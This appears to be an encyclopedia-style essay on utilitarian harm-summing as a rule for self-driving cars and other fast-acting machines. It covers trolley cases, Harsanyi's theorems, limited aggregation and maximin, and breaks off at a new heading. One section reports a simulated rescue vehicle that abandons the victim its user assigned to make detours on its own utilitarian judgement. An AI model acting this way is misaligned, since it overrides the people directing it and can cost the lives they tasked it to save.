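# Utilitarian aggregation as a rule for machine decisions under extreme time pressure

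## Utilitarian rules, moral dilemmas and machines that must act in milliseconds

Utilitarian aggregation is the rule of adding up the gains and losses each action would bring to everyone it affects, then choosing the action with the best total. Some philosophers and engineers have considered it as a rule for machines, particularly those that must act within a fraction of a second when every option may injure someone. The usual example is a self-driving car about to crash, and engineers have worked out the idea in most detail for driving.

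### Three claims and a formula

The rule is based on utilitarianism, a moral theory that combines three claims. Consequentialism is the claim that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Welfarism, as the economist Amartya Sen defined it in *Equality of What?* (1979), is the claim that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities (the levels of well-being) in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that the better outcome is the one with the larger total well-being, counting each person equally.

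A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. This theory makes consequences decisive but leaves out well-being. Someone who ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, a rule called maximin, accepts welfarism but not the sum. So someone can object to adding harms together and still care about consequences. The sum also differs from the popular slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", because an act can benefit most people and still lower the total if the few it harms lose enough.

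Since nobody knows for certain what an act will lead to, a usable version of the rule weights each outcome by its probability. For an act a with possible outcomes o, each of which changes the well-being of persons 1 to n by the amounts w₁ to wₙ, the expected total is

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × [w₁(o) + w₂(o) + … + wₙ(o)]

and the rule is to take the act with the highest V. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example. A 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives in expectation and a 50 percent chance of saving 150 is worth 75, so the rule favours the long shot. Nine times in ten that choice will save nobody, and on this version of the theory it was still the right one.

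In driving software the formula usually appears upside down, as a sum of harms to make as small as possible. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the risk to a road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). This product is the expected harm. They count bodily injury only, and deliberately ignore damage to property and the age or gender of the people involved. (Their planner also weighs the total against other principles, such as an equal spread of risk, so it is not purely utilitarian.)

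Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car can brake in its lane, with a 40 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian at severity 0.5. Or it can swerve instead, which cuts that chance to 10 percent but adds a 30 percent chance of striking a parked lorry and hurting the passenger at severity 0.3. Braking has an expected harm of 0.20. Swerving has an expected harm of 0.14, the sum of 0.05 for the pedestrian and 0.09 for the passenger. The rule therefore selects the swerve, although it endangers a passenger who would be safe if the car braked. A machine that computes this sum before acting uses it as a decision procedure, whereas most utilitarians have offered it as a standard for what makes an act right.

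### The runaway tram and the car that cannot stop

Philosophers most often test the rule with a dilemma from Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one death would save five people, yet she assumed that people would tell the driver to steer towards the one man and would be appalled at the judge.

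*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) replaces the judge with a surgeon. Five patients will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man in for his yearly check-up is a match, but he refuses to give up his life for them. In an informal poll, everyone Thomson asked about the two cases said that the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. One person dies and five live in both cases, so a rule that compares only those totals cannot distinguish them.

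Foot's explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The surgeon would injure one person to help five, whereas the driver will injure somebody on either track and so should do the least injury he can. Thomson replied with a bystander who can throw a switch to divert the trolley. If he does nothing, he merely lets five people die and kills nobody, yet Thomson thought he may throw the switch. A car already heading for a group of pedestrians looks more like the driver than the bystander, because if it runs them down, it kills them rather than merely letting them die.

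In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) consider three cases in which a car cannot avoid killing someone: several pedestrians or one passer-by; one pedestrian or its own passenger; and several pedestrians or its own passenger. They call a car "utilitarian" if it minimises the number of casualties. They concede that such situations look unlikely, but argue that with millions of vehicles on the road even improbable events will happen, and that programmers have to write some rule for them beforehand.

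*Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023) points out that by the time a human driver realises a crash is coming, it is usually too late to compare the options, whereas a computer could perhaps calculate the probable result of each. The utilitarian proposal depends on whether computers can actually do this in time.

In their surveys, Bonnefon and colleagues also assumed that everyone knows exactly who will die, which is almost never true on a real road. Foot saw the same weakness in her own example, and remarked that the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. A more realistic dilemma is an unavoidable-harm case, in which every available option carries a serious risk of injuring someone. Such a case is an extreme form of what happens all the time in traffic, where almost any manoeuvre shifts a little risk from one person to another.

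Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 ordinary traffic scenes. In one of them, a left turn at a junction, a car that minimised only its own risk pulled out ahead of an approaching vehicle, while a car that minimised everyone's combined risk waited for it to pass. Across all the scenes, the second policy raised the car's own risk by about 7 to 9 percent compared with the first, and lowered the risk to each other road user by about 8 to 22 percent. These results illustrate the argument for aggregation, though only in simulation.

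### Two rival accounts of right action

Rights-based theories hold that each person has claims against others, such as the claim not to be killed or used as a mere tool. These claims limit what anyone may do to that person, and philosophers call such limits constraints. On these theories, increasing total well-being is not by itself enough to justify violating a constraint.

Virtue-based theories start from character and hold that the right act is what a just and sensible person would do in the circumstances. Finding that act takes practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what matters in a situation and respond well without deriving the answer from a rule. The Ethics Centre's *Big Thinker Philippa Foot* contrasts this focus on the kind of person acting with the focus of duty-based theories on the action.

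Engineers have sometimes turned these ideas into code rather roughly. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) compares two algorithms. One, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, steers into whichever collision is predicted to cause the least severe injury. The other, named after Immanuel Kant, the philosopher of duty, keeps the car on its original course whatever lies ahead. But staying on course is a poor proxy for respecting rights. On Foot's account, a tram driver who stays on course and kills five men does them an injury, and he should have steered towards the one man instead. Virtue ethics offers no rule to program, and *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* names only consequentialism and duty-based ethics as the approaches that people commonly apply to self-driving cars.

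### The planning cycle

Unlike a tram driver in a thought experiment, who makes one choice, the software of a moving machine makes decisions repeatedly. In each planning cycle, it senses the surroundings, predicts how they will change, compares the available options and issues a command. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how the driving system Apollo divides this work. A sensing component sends data about the objects around the car to a planning component, which computes a trajectory (a path with speeds for the next few seconds) and passes it to a control component. FrenetiX, another planner in the same study, computes a new trajectory in every cycle, even when the old one would still work.

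The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues shows what happens inside the planning step:

1. The software generates many candidate trajectories from the car's current position and speed, and attaches to each one a risk for every road user.
2. It sorts the candidates into levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and stays available only in case nothing better exists.
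3. It computes a cost for each candidate in the best level that has any. In normal driving the cost covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination; when no valid trajectory is left, it covers risk alone.
4. The car starts to follow the cheapest trajectory, and one time step later the software returns to the first step.

Utilitarian aggregation belongs in the third step, as a way of computing the cost. It does not determine which trajectories are on the list, and it takes as given the forecasts of what other people will do and how badly a collision would hurt them.

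The driving system in *Beyond Planning* (2026) has to finish each cycle in 50 milliseconds, or 20 cycles a second, and perception takes about 16 of those milliseconds. *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026) reports a median of 176 milliseconds from laser scan to movement command, within a 400-millisecond planning cycle, for a four-legged robot that walks through mines. Reading the scanner took about 84 milliseconds, analysing the terrain about 41, and planning the route 29. In both machines, perceiving the surroundings takes longer than choosing what to do.

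Repeated planning also changes the dilemma. A planner that runs every 50 milliseconds can revise its choice some twenty times in the last second before an impact, while a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 centimetres between revisions. The next cycle can correct a poor choice, but the room for correction shrinks each time because the car cannot undo a swerve it has already begun.

### What counts as extreme time pressure

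A decision is under extreme time pressure here when the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment at which acting would help is too short for a person to notice, understand and step in. Many urgent decisions do not qualify because they leave people enough time to do this. The threshold depends on human speed, however fast the computer is.

Collision avoidance often meets this definition. An alert driver needs about a second to see a hazard and begin to brake, and a passenger who has been reading needs much longer. Automatic missile defence meets it too. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers a kilometre in three seconds, which is why some warships carry guns with a mode in which they detect, track and fire without a separate human order for each target. A person decides beforehand whether to switch that mode on.

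Hospital triage raises the same moral question but does not meet the definition. Foot imagined a patient who needs a hospital's whole supply of a scarce drug to survive, and five others who each need only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five. But doctors facing that choice normally have at least minutes to decide, and can ask a colleague or change their minds when a patient's condition changes. A chat assistant that gives medical or legal advice also falls outside the definition, because although the advice may be terrible, a person still has to act on it and has time to doubt it.

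Both kinds of decision can occur inside one vehicle. *REINS* (2026) describes a driving planner that uses a large language model to write a new rule whenever no existing rule fits the situation. Writing the rule takes about 1.6 seconds on average, or about eight control cycles. Under the paper's proposed schedule for real driving, a cautious fallback action, ready in about 2.6 milliseconds, controls the car in the meantime, and the new rule applies only to later encounters.

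Extreme time pressure therefore affects only how a machine applies a rule. The engineers, companies and legislators who decide what a car should minimise can argue about it for years.

### Three separate questions

Deciding whether a machine should add up harms under extreme time pressure involves three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

One question is whether the software can compute the utilitarian sum in time. Driving systems sometimes fail to produce any plan before their deadline, even without ethical calculations. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports road tests in which a driving model called DriveVA took a median of 1.5 seconds to get from its newest input frame to a finished plan, against a limit of 1.2 seconds.

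Another question is whether the numbers that go into the sum are good enough. Tolksdorf and colleagues needed to know how uncertain other road users would be about what the car was going to do next. Models that predict this are still at an early stage, so the researchers set three levels of uncertainty by hand and tried each.

The last question is whether the right answer is a sum at all, and neither faster computers nor better sensors would help settle it. Thomson's surgeon has time to ask for consent and knows that his transplants always succeed, yet a count of lives still favours killing the young man.

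## Adding harms across people: the argument and its limits

Jeremy Bentham said to sum the good and bad that an act brings to each person, but he gave no reason for summing in particular. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) observes that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason in the 1950s, when he proved that anyone who accepts a few modest principles about risk has to rank outcomes by a sum. His proofs are still the strongest case for a machine that adds up harms.

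### Three premises about risk

Harsanyi's social-aggregation theorem of 1955 concerns prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 40 percent chance of a broken leg and a 60 percent chance of no injury. A car that cannot be sure how a manoeuvre will end is choosing between prospects too. The theorem has three premises:

1. What is better or worse for each person, taken separately, obeys expected utility theory.
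2. What is better or worse overall also obeys expected utility theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how things will turn out).

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. Completeness requires that any two prospects can be ranked. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both does not reverse the order. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome is so terrible that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

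These axioms make it possible to measure how bad an injury is by the risks worth running to avoid it. Take a crash victim called Ann, and give her a utility of 1 if she is unhurt and 0 if she dies. Suppose that a broken leg is exactly as bad for her as a 2 percent risk of death with a 98 percent chance of no injury. Then a broken leg has a utility of 0.98 on her scale. (This number and those that follow are invented.)

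From the three premises Harsanyi derived the formula

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, or W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

where W is the overall value of an outcome, uᵢ is its utility for person i, and wᵢ is a positive weight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive it for two people who are sharing out fruit, and the same steps work for injuries. Let W be 1 if Ann and Bob are both unhurt and 0 if both die. Suppose a crash may leave Ann with a broken leg, at 0.98, and Bob with concussion, at 0.95 on his own scale. Now compare two coin tosses:

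- In the shared toss, heads leaves Ann with the broken leg and Bob with the concussion, and tails kills both.
- In the split toss, heads leaves Ann with the broken leg and kills Bob, and tails kills Ann and leaves Bob with the concussion.

Ann faces the same even chance of a broken leg or death in both tosses, and Bob the same even chance of concussion or death. By the Pareto principle, then, the tosses are equally good. Because overall value obeys expected utility theory, the value of each toss is the average of its two outcomes:

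½ W(leg, concussion) + ½ × 0 = ½ W(leg, death) + ½ W(death, concussion)

Doubling both sides gives W(leg, concussion) = W(leg, death) + W(death, concussion). The value of the joint outcome is now the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob.

When Bob's fate is fixed, the Pareto principle makes the overall ranking follow Ann's. So W(leg, death) is 0.98 × w, where w is the value of the outcome in which Ann is unhurt and Bob dies. Likewise, W(death, concussion) is 0.95 × v, where v is the value of the outcome in which Bob is unhurt and Ann dies. The total is 0.98w + 0.95v, a weighted sum. The addition comes from the arithmetic of probability, and the Pareto principle extends it from chances to people, so the argument doesn't have to assume at the start that harms to different people add up.

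### Why everyone should count equally

The theorem does not require equal weights for everyone, so a manufacturer could give its passenger ten times the weight of a pedestrian and still satisfy all three premises. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves otherwise defends Harsanyi but accepts the criticism that his theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

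Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the weights equal by adding a principle of impartiality, under which an outcome gets neither better nor worse when people merely swap levels of well-being. If swapping Ann's level with Bob's never changes the total, their utility scales can differ only by a constant, which cancels out in any comparison of outcomes. The formula then becomes a plain sum, W = Σ uᵢ.

Impartiality makes sense only if we can compare how well off different people are. Harsanyi thought people do this all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes and upbringing, though he admitted that nobody can check the result directly. Driving software avoids the problem by giving an injury the same score whoever suffers it. This is only roughly impartial about well-being, because a broken finger does far more harm to a concert violinist than to most people.

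Harsanyi had another argument, which builds impartiality in from the start. Imagine an observer who has to rank outcomes without knowing who she will be, and who has an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If she is rational, she maximises her expected utility, which is

(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

or the average utility of the group. When the number of people is fixed, the average and the total rank outcomes identically. Applied to the six men on Foot's tram tracks, the argument is simple. An observer who might be any one of them survives with probability 5/6 if the driver steers towards the one man, and with probability 1/6 if he steers towards the five.

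Some critics distrust any argument that draws ethical conclusions from choices between gambles. Harsanyi offered them a third theorem, first developed by the economist Marcus Fleming, which does not use probability. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, everyone else's situation has no bearing on which outcome is better. With at least three people and some technical conditions, this also implies that outcomes should be ranked by a sum across people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi thought critics must defeat all three theorems to refute his case.

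### A fair chance, and a fair result

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that overall value obeys expected utility theory. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) restates his example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B, and can either give the good to A or toss a coin for it. If giving it to either citizen is equally good, the independence axiom implies that the toss is no better. Yet many people think the toss is better, because it gives B a chance. The same objection applies to a car that can miss only one of two pedestrians. If we simply add up harms, a car that always hits the one on the left is just as good as a car that picks at random.

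Harsanyi replied in 1975 that giving moral importance to artificial lotteries leads to very counterintuitive policies. The philosopher John Broome accepts more of the objection. He argues that if B has suffered unfairness by never getting a chance, that unfairness is part of the outcome, so the toss can be counted as better without breaking any axiom. This preserves the theorem, but it is little help for software that scores only bodily injuries, because an unfair injury and a fair one get the same number.

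Epstein and Segal agreed with Diamond and worked out what his view implies. They kept the Pareto principle and replaced independence with weaker axioms, including one that makes tossing a coin strictly better when two options are equally good overall but people disagree about which is better for them. Overall value must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, so it can include products as well as sums. A simple example is W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂. Giving the good to A yields utilities of 1 and 0, so W = 1. Tossing a coin gives each person an expected utility of ½, so W = 1.25.

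The formula causes a problem for a machine that plans repeatedly. Once the coin has landed and A is due to receive the good, A again has everything and B has nothing, so under the formula another toss is better. A planner that starts afresh every 50 milliseconds would keep tossing, and the car might waver between two pedestrians until it hit one of them. To be fair in Diamond's sense, the software has to keep a record that it has already tossed.

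Other critics reject the Pareto principle. In the shared toss above, Ann and Bob live or die together, whereas in the split toss exactly one of them dies. Each faces the same risk either way, so the tosses are equally good under the principle. Someone who cares about equality in the outcome may prefer the shared toss, and someone who especially fears losing everybody may prefer the split one. Fleurbaey argues in *Assessing risky social situations* that anyone who wants to favour equality must give up either the Pareto principle or expected utility theory for society. Giving up either is a serious loss, but people who regard indifference to distribution as a fatal flaw in utilitarianism may accept it.

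The Pareto principle is also doubtful when people disagree about the facts. Two people may both welcome a bet because each is sure of winning. They cannot both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason to call the bet good. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems do not carry over from risk, where the probabilities are known, to uncertainty, where they are not. A car avoids the disagreement by using a single set of probabilities for everyone. The sum then reflects what would be good for each person if the car's probabilities were right.

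### Is utility the same thing as well-being?

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected to Harsanyi's argument without disputing any of its three premises. They accepted that he had proved something about sums of utilities, but denied that the result was utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi's utilities are numbers constructed from the ranking of gambles, and the proof does not show that these numbers rise in proportion to well-being.

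Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Compare two outcomes for two people: in the first, each has 5 units of well-being, and in the second, one has 10 and the other has 0. Total well-being is 10 in both, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first and about 3.2 in the second. Someone who adds up these utilities is a prioritarian, meaning they give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

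Harsanyi thought that Sen was just refusing to call a thing by its name, and described Sen's proposal as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk later gave a better defence. They concede that Sen is right and ask what else is needed to get from Harsanyi's theorem to utilitarianism. The theorem links the correct attitude to inequality with the correct attitude to risk. If it is just as good for a person to gamble all their well-being on double or nothing as to keep it, utility is proportional to well-being and utilitarianism follows. If keeping it is better, prioritarianism follows. As Broome pointed out, indifference to such a gamble looks implausible at first. The best support for it is indirect. Impartiality requires everyone's utility scale to reflect the same attitude to risk, and neutrality seems the least arbitrary attitude to share.

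Greaves goes further and argues that the dispute is about the word "well-being". She suggests that before decision theory the word did not refer to one exact quantity, so Harsanyi had no independent scale to get wrong. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate her point with boxes in a warehouse. It may be obvious which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height, surface area or volume until somebody chooses a measure.

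Other ways of putting numbers on well-being also have problems. One method used in health economics measures a small benefit by how many people would have to receive it to matter as much as one person receiving a large benefit. This method assumes that benefits to different people add up, so it cannot be used to prove that they do.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) offer a formal reply to Sen. They start with a ranking of riskless outcomes by total utility and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They then prove that anyone else who meets those conditions must use a weighted version of the same total. Their proof helps people who already find the utilitarian ranking meaningful, but a critic can still reject the assumption about lotteries.

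Whoever is right about the word, Harsanyi's theorem supports adding numbers that come from trade-offs under risk, such as Ann's 0.98. If engineers instead convert a medical injury scale to run from 0 to 1, the theorem does not justify adding the scores.

### Two hundred bruises and a death

An automated tram is carrying 200 standing passengers when a man falls onto the track ahead. If it brakes hard, it will stop in time, but every passenger will suffer a minor injury. If it brakes gently, nobody on board will be hurt, but the man will die. If a death counts as 1 and each minor injury as 0.01, hard braking causes a total harm of 200 × 0.01 = 2 and gentle braking a total of 1. A rule that minimises total harm would therefore have the tram brake gently and let the man die.

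Most people would find this verdict appalling. A defender of the sum can question the scores. Scoring a bruise at 0.01 on Harsanyi's scale means that it is as bad for a passenger as a 1 in 100 risk of death, and hardly anyone would run that risk to avoid a bruise. If the acceptable risk is more like 1 in 100,000, the 200 bruises add up to only 0.002 and the tram should brake hard. This is a good reply for any tram that could exist, but it only moves the tipping point. Above 100,000 bruises, the bruises outweigh the death again, and a company that sets the braking rule for thousands of vehicles may well be dealing with numbers like that.

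Many philosophers therefore think it is a mistake to add harms across people. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. It makes sense for someone to endure an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. But the man on the track gets nothing from the passengers' comfort. Harsanyi's imaginary observer seems open to the same objection, since she treats different people's lives as if they were different ways her own life might go.

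Utilitarians reply that the sum does take individuals seriously, because it counts every person's loss in full and the Pareto principle allows only individuals' interests to count. They can add that no rule compensates everyone when somebody must lose. A driver who steers towards the five men leaves five people uncompensated instead of one. This is a fair answer when the harms are equally serious, but it does not explain why 200 trivial losses should together outweigh a man's claim to his life.

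John Taurek took the most radical position in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), denying that the suffering of different people adds up to a larger suffering, since nobody experiences the total. In his version of Foot's case, a scarce drug can save either one person or five others. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. He argued that if the one person owned the drug, that person could use it to save himself without doing wrong, so it is hard to see why a stranger must regard the five deaths as the worse outcome.

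Taurek would also toss a coin between one person and a thousand, which is a problem for his view. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), defended saving the greater number without adding claims together. Suppose a rescuer can save either of two people but not both, and their claims balance. If a third person could be saved along with one of them and the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, the third person can reasonably complain that his life has made no difference. His claim should therefore break the tie. Critics answer that his claim breaks the tie only when combined with the claim of the other person on his side, which looks like adding claims together.

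Taurek's position is also weaker for machines than for individual rescuers. He accepted that an official rescue service could have a duty to save the larger group, if the people it serves had adopted that policy before any of them knew where they would be when disaster struck. People who argue about how cars should be programmed are in much the same situation.

### Adding only what is comparable

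In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment in a transmitter room has fallen on the arm of Jones, a television technician, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought one should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. In his theory, an objection to a principle must come from an individual's point of view, and no single viewer's annoyance compares with an hour of agony.

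Comparing people one pair at a time works well in Jones's case but badly when the smaller harms are still serious, since most people would let one person die to save a great many from lifelong paralysis. Alex Voorhoeve tried to accommodate both judgements in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He argues that we may add up only those claims that are strong enough to be relevant when compared with the strongest claim against them. His test is roughly whether a person may put his own smaller claim ahead of a stranger's larger one. Someone may perhaps save himself from paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, so paralysis can count against a death. A bruise is too minor to count, because he may not let a stranger die to spare himself one.

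Suppose, for illustration, that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it. In the tram case, each passenger's claim of 0.01 is far below a tenth of the man's claim of 1, so the passengers' claims are not counted and the tram brakes hard. If hard braking would instead cause 20 serious injuries scored at 0.2 each, those claims would count, and their total of 4 would outweigh the man's death.

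This verdict on the tram is much more attractive than the sum's, but it comes at a price that matters to programmers. Imagine a machine that can do one of three things:

| Option | People it saves | Harm it spares each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 (death) | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 0.03 | 3 |

If only A and B are available, the machine should choose B. If only B and C are available, it should choose C, because 0.03 is more than a tenth of 0.2. But if only A and C are available, it should choose A, because 0.03 is less than a tenth of 1, so the pairwise choices form a cycle.

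When all three options are available, the threat of death makes the claims behind C irrelevant, and the machine should choose B. So whether B or C is right depends on whether A is also available. Voorhoeve defended this feature, arguing that a new option can bring a new claim that changes which other claims matter. But in a planner that generates its own candidate trajectories, a trajectory the car never takes can change which of the others it follows.

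Alastair Norcross had already argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997), using a chain of small steps, that there is no good place to stop adding. For example, suppose 100 deaths are replaced with a somewhat larger number of injuries that are very slightly less bad than death. Most people will agree that this is worse. Each step makes the injury a tenth less severe and the number of victims a fifth larger. After 44 steps, there are about 305,000 injuries, each with a severity score just under 0.01, where death scores 1. If every step made things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then 305,000 minor injuries are worse than 100 deaths.

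Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject transitivity or find a step that did not make things worse. Supporters of limited aggregation usually look for such a step, but it is hard to explain why a tiny difference in severity matters so much at that step and no other. Norcross also pointed out that societies already trade lives for small conveniences. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would almost certainly save many lives in the United States, yet few people think it is wrong to allow faster driving. The natural answer is that fast driving imposes only a tiny risk on each person, which is different from letting a particular man die on the track.

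Joe Horton attacked that answer in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020). His objection can be put in terms of cars, again with invented numbers. A car can either spare one stranger a sprained wrist or spare another stranger a one in a million risk of death. Surely it should spare the wrist. If a fleet faces ten million such choices, each involving two new people, and every car spares the wrist, ten million people avoid a sprain and about ten people die. But if the fleet's owner had to choose directly between ten lives and ten million wrists, limited aggregation would require him to save the lives. A series of right choices therefore seems to add up to a wrong one.

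Defenders can respond by discounting each claim by its probability. The fleet may then prevent the wrist injuries, because no individual's claim against doing so rests on more than a one in a million chance of death. But on this view, a death that is almost certain to happen to somebody counts for very little until the victim is identified. A pedestrian could gain or lose protection just because a sensor had identified which of several people the car would hit.

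Alternatively, they can judge claims by what finally happens to people. The ten who die then have overwhelming claims, and the fleet must accept the wrist injuries to save them. But the same reasoning would rule out most ordinary driving, since millions of convenient journeys, taken together, are also sure to kill someone. Horton concluded that the only plausible solution is to add up all the claims. Someone who is certain about the Jones case may prefer to accept one of these awkward results, but the argument is especially hard to avoid in traffic, where nearly every choice involves small risks to strangers.

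Software that multiplies probability by severity already implements Horton's position. If death is scored at 1 and a bruise at 0.01, a 1 percent chance of death and a bruise that is sure to happen each add 0.01 to the total. To apply Voorhoeve's rule, a programmer would have to keep probability and severity separate.

### Looking only at the worst off

Maximin, which compares options only by how the worst-off person fares, also appears in driving software as a way of combining risks. Rawls reached it from a starting point much like Harsanyi's, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it. But he did not let them assume an equal chance of every place, and he argued that without probabilities they would guard against ending up in the worst one.

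Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. He objected in 1975 that a person who followed it in daily life could never fly to another city for a better job, because the plane might crash.

Derek Leben applied Rawls's idea to cars in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). For each manoeuvre, his algorithm estimates every affected person's probability of survival. It then selects the manoeuvre that gives the person least likely to survive the best chance. Leben argues that self-interested people would agree to this rule from a fair starting point. In the tram case, the man has no chance of survival if the tram brakes gently, while the passengers are very likely to survive hard braking. The tram therefore brakes hard, however many passengers this would bruise.

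Geoff Keeling objected in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that this gives the claims of the worst-off person too much weight. An invented case shows how much. A car can brake or swerve, and its choice affects one pedestrian and nine cyclists:

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's chance of survival | Each cyclist's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
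| Brake | 10% | 95% | 8.65 |
| Swerve | 11% | 12% | 1.19 |

The lowest chance of survival is 10 percent if the car brakes and 11 percent if it swerves, so maximin selects the swerve. The pedestrian gains one percentage point, and more than seven other people can be expected to die as a result. People in a fair starting position seem unlikely to agree to that, particularly if each was nine times as likely to be a cyclist as to be the pedestrian. Maximin goes wrong here because it lets the smallest gain for the worst-off person outweigh any harm to others, whereas the sum goes wrong on the tram because enough small harms can outweigh anything.

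Plain maximin also ranks one death and five deaths equally, because the worst-off person dies in both cases. Leximin, a common repair, breaks the tie by comparing the second worst-off person in each case, then the third, and so on. With one man on one track and five on the other, the second worst-off person survives only if the tram heads for the one man, so leximin favors saving the five.

The repair fails if the machine can randomise. If it tosses a coin to choose between the tracks, each of the six men has a 50 percent chance of survival, so the lowest chance rises from zero to 50 percent. Both maximin and leximin then recommend the toss, as Taurek would have done. An algorithm that compares only definite manoeuvres avoids this result, but only because its programmers excluded random choices.

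## How programs turn a sum of harms into an action

One of the first programs to apply utilitarian aggregation was Jeremy, named after Bentham, which Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in *Towards Machine Ethics* (2004). A user entered the possible actions and the people each would affect, then estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the effect on each person would be, how long it would last and how likely it was. Jeremy multiplied the three numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The arithmetic was trivial. The hard part was finding the options and estimating the numbers, which the user did for Jeremy but a machine that acts on its own has to do itself. The user could also ignore Jeremy's recommendation.

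### A rescue vehicle that abandons its task

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated a rescue vehicle whose user orders it to fetch one particular victim. On the way it may come across others. In September 2026 they compared several programs for deciding when the vehicle should leave its assigned task to help someone else. The utilitarian program scores a situation as

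U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

where "rescued" is the number of people already delivered to safety and "carried" is the number on board. When the vehicle has a free place and another victim is waiting within five cells on the map, the program calculates what U would be just after picking that victim up. If this is higher than U now, the vehicle makes the detour and then returns to its original task.

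Suppose the extra victim is four cells away over safe ground. Picking her up adds 50 points and the trip subtracts about 4, so the vehicle goes. The detour may make it too late to save the victim it was sent for, and his death subtracts 100 points. But the calculation stops at the pick-up, and he will usually die after that, so the program leaves his death out of the decision.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran five programs on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map had five victims, who could wait 45 time units, and several hazardous areas that the vehicle was supposed to avoid. An "amoral" program followed the order. A "deontic" (duty-based) program also followed it but kept out of hazardous areas. The utilitarian program made detours, and a combined program made them only when they broke no rule. A "dutiful" program added the requirement that the vehicle still be able to reach its assigned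 victim in time, and allowed one detour per mission.

When hazards did not slow the vehicle down, the amoral program completed its assigned rescue every time. The deontic and dutiful programs did so in 81 percent of cases, the utilitarian one in 63 percent and the combined one in 51 percent. When each hazardous cell added a delay of five time units, the amoral program fell to 73 percent and the utilitarian one came last. The dutiful program stayed at 81 percent and rescued the most people on average. Without the delay, it rescued an average of 1.54 people per mission, and the combined program rescued 1.36.

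Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making. But their experiment is weak evidence against adding up harms, because the utilitarian program stops adding before the end of the mission and so leaves out the assigned victim's death. The dutiful program's extra condition makes the vehicle look further ahead, which may explain much of its success.

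### From a forecast to an expected injury

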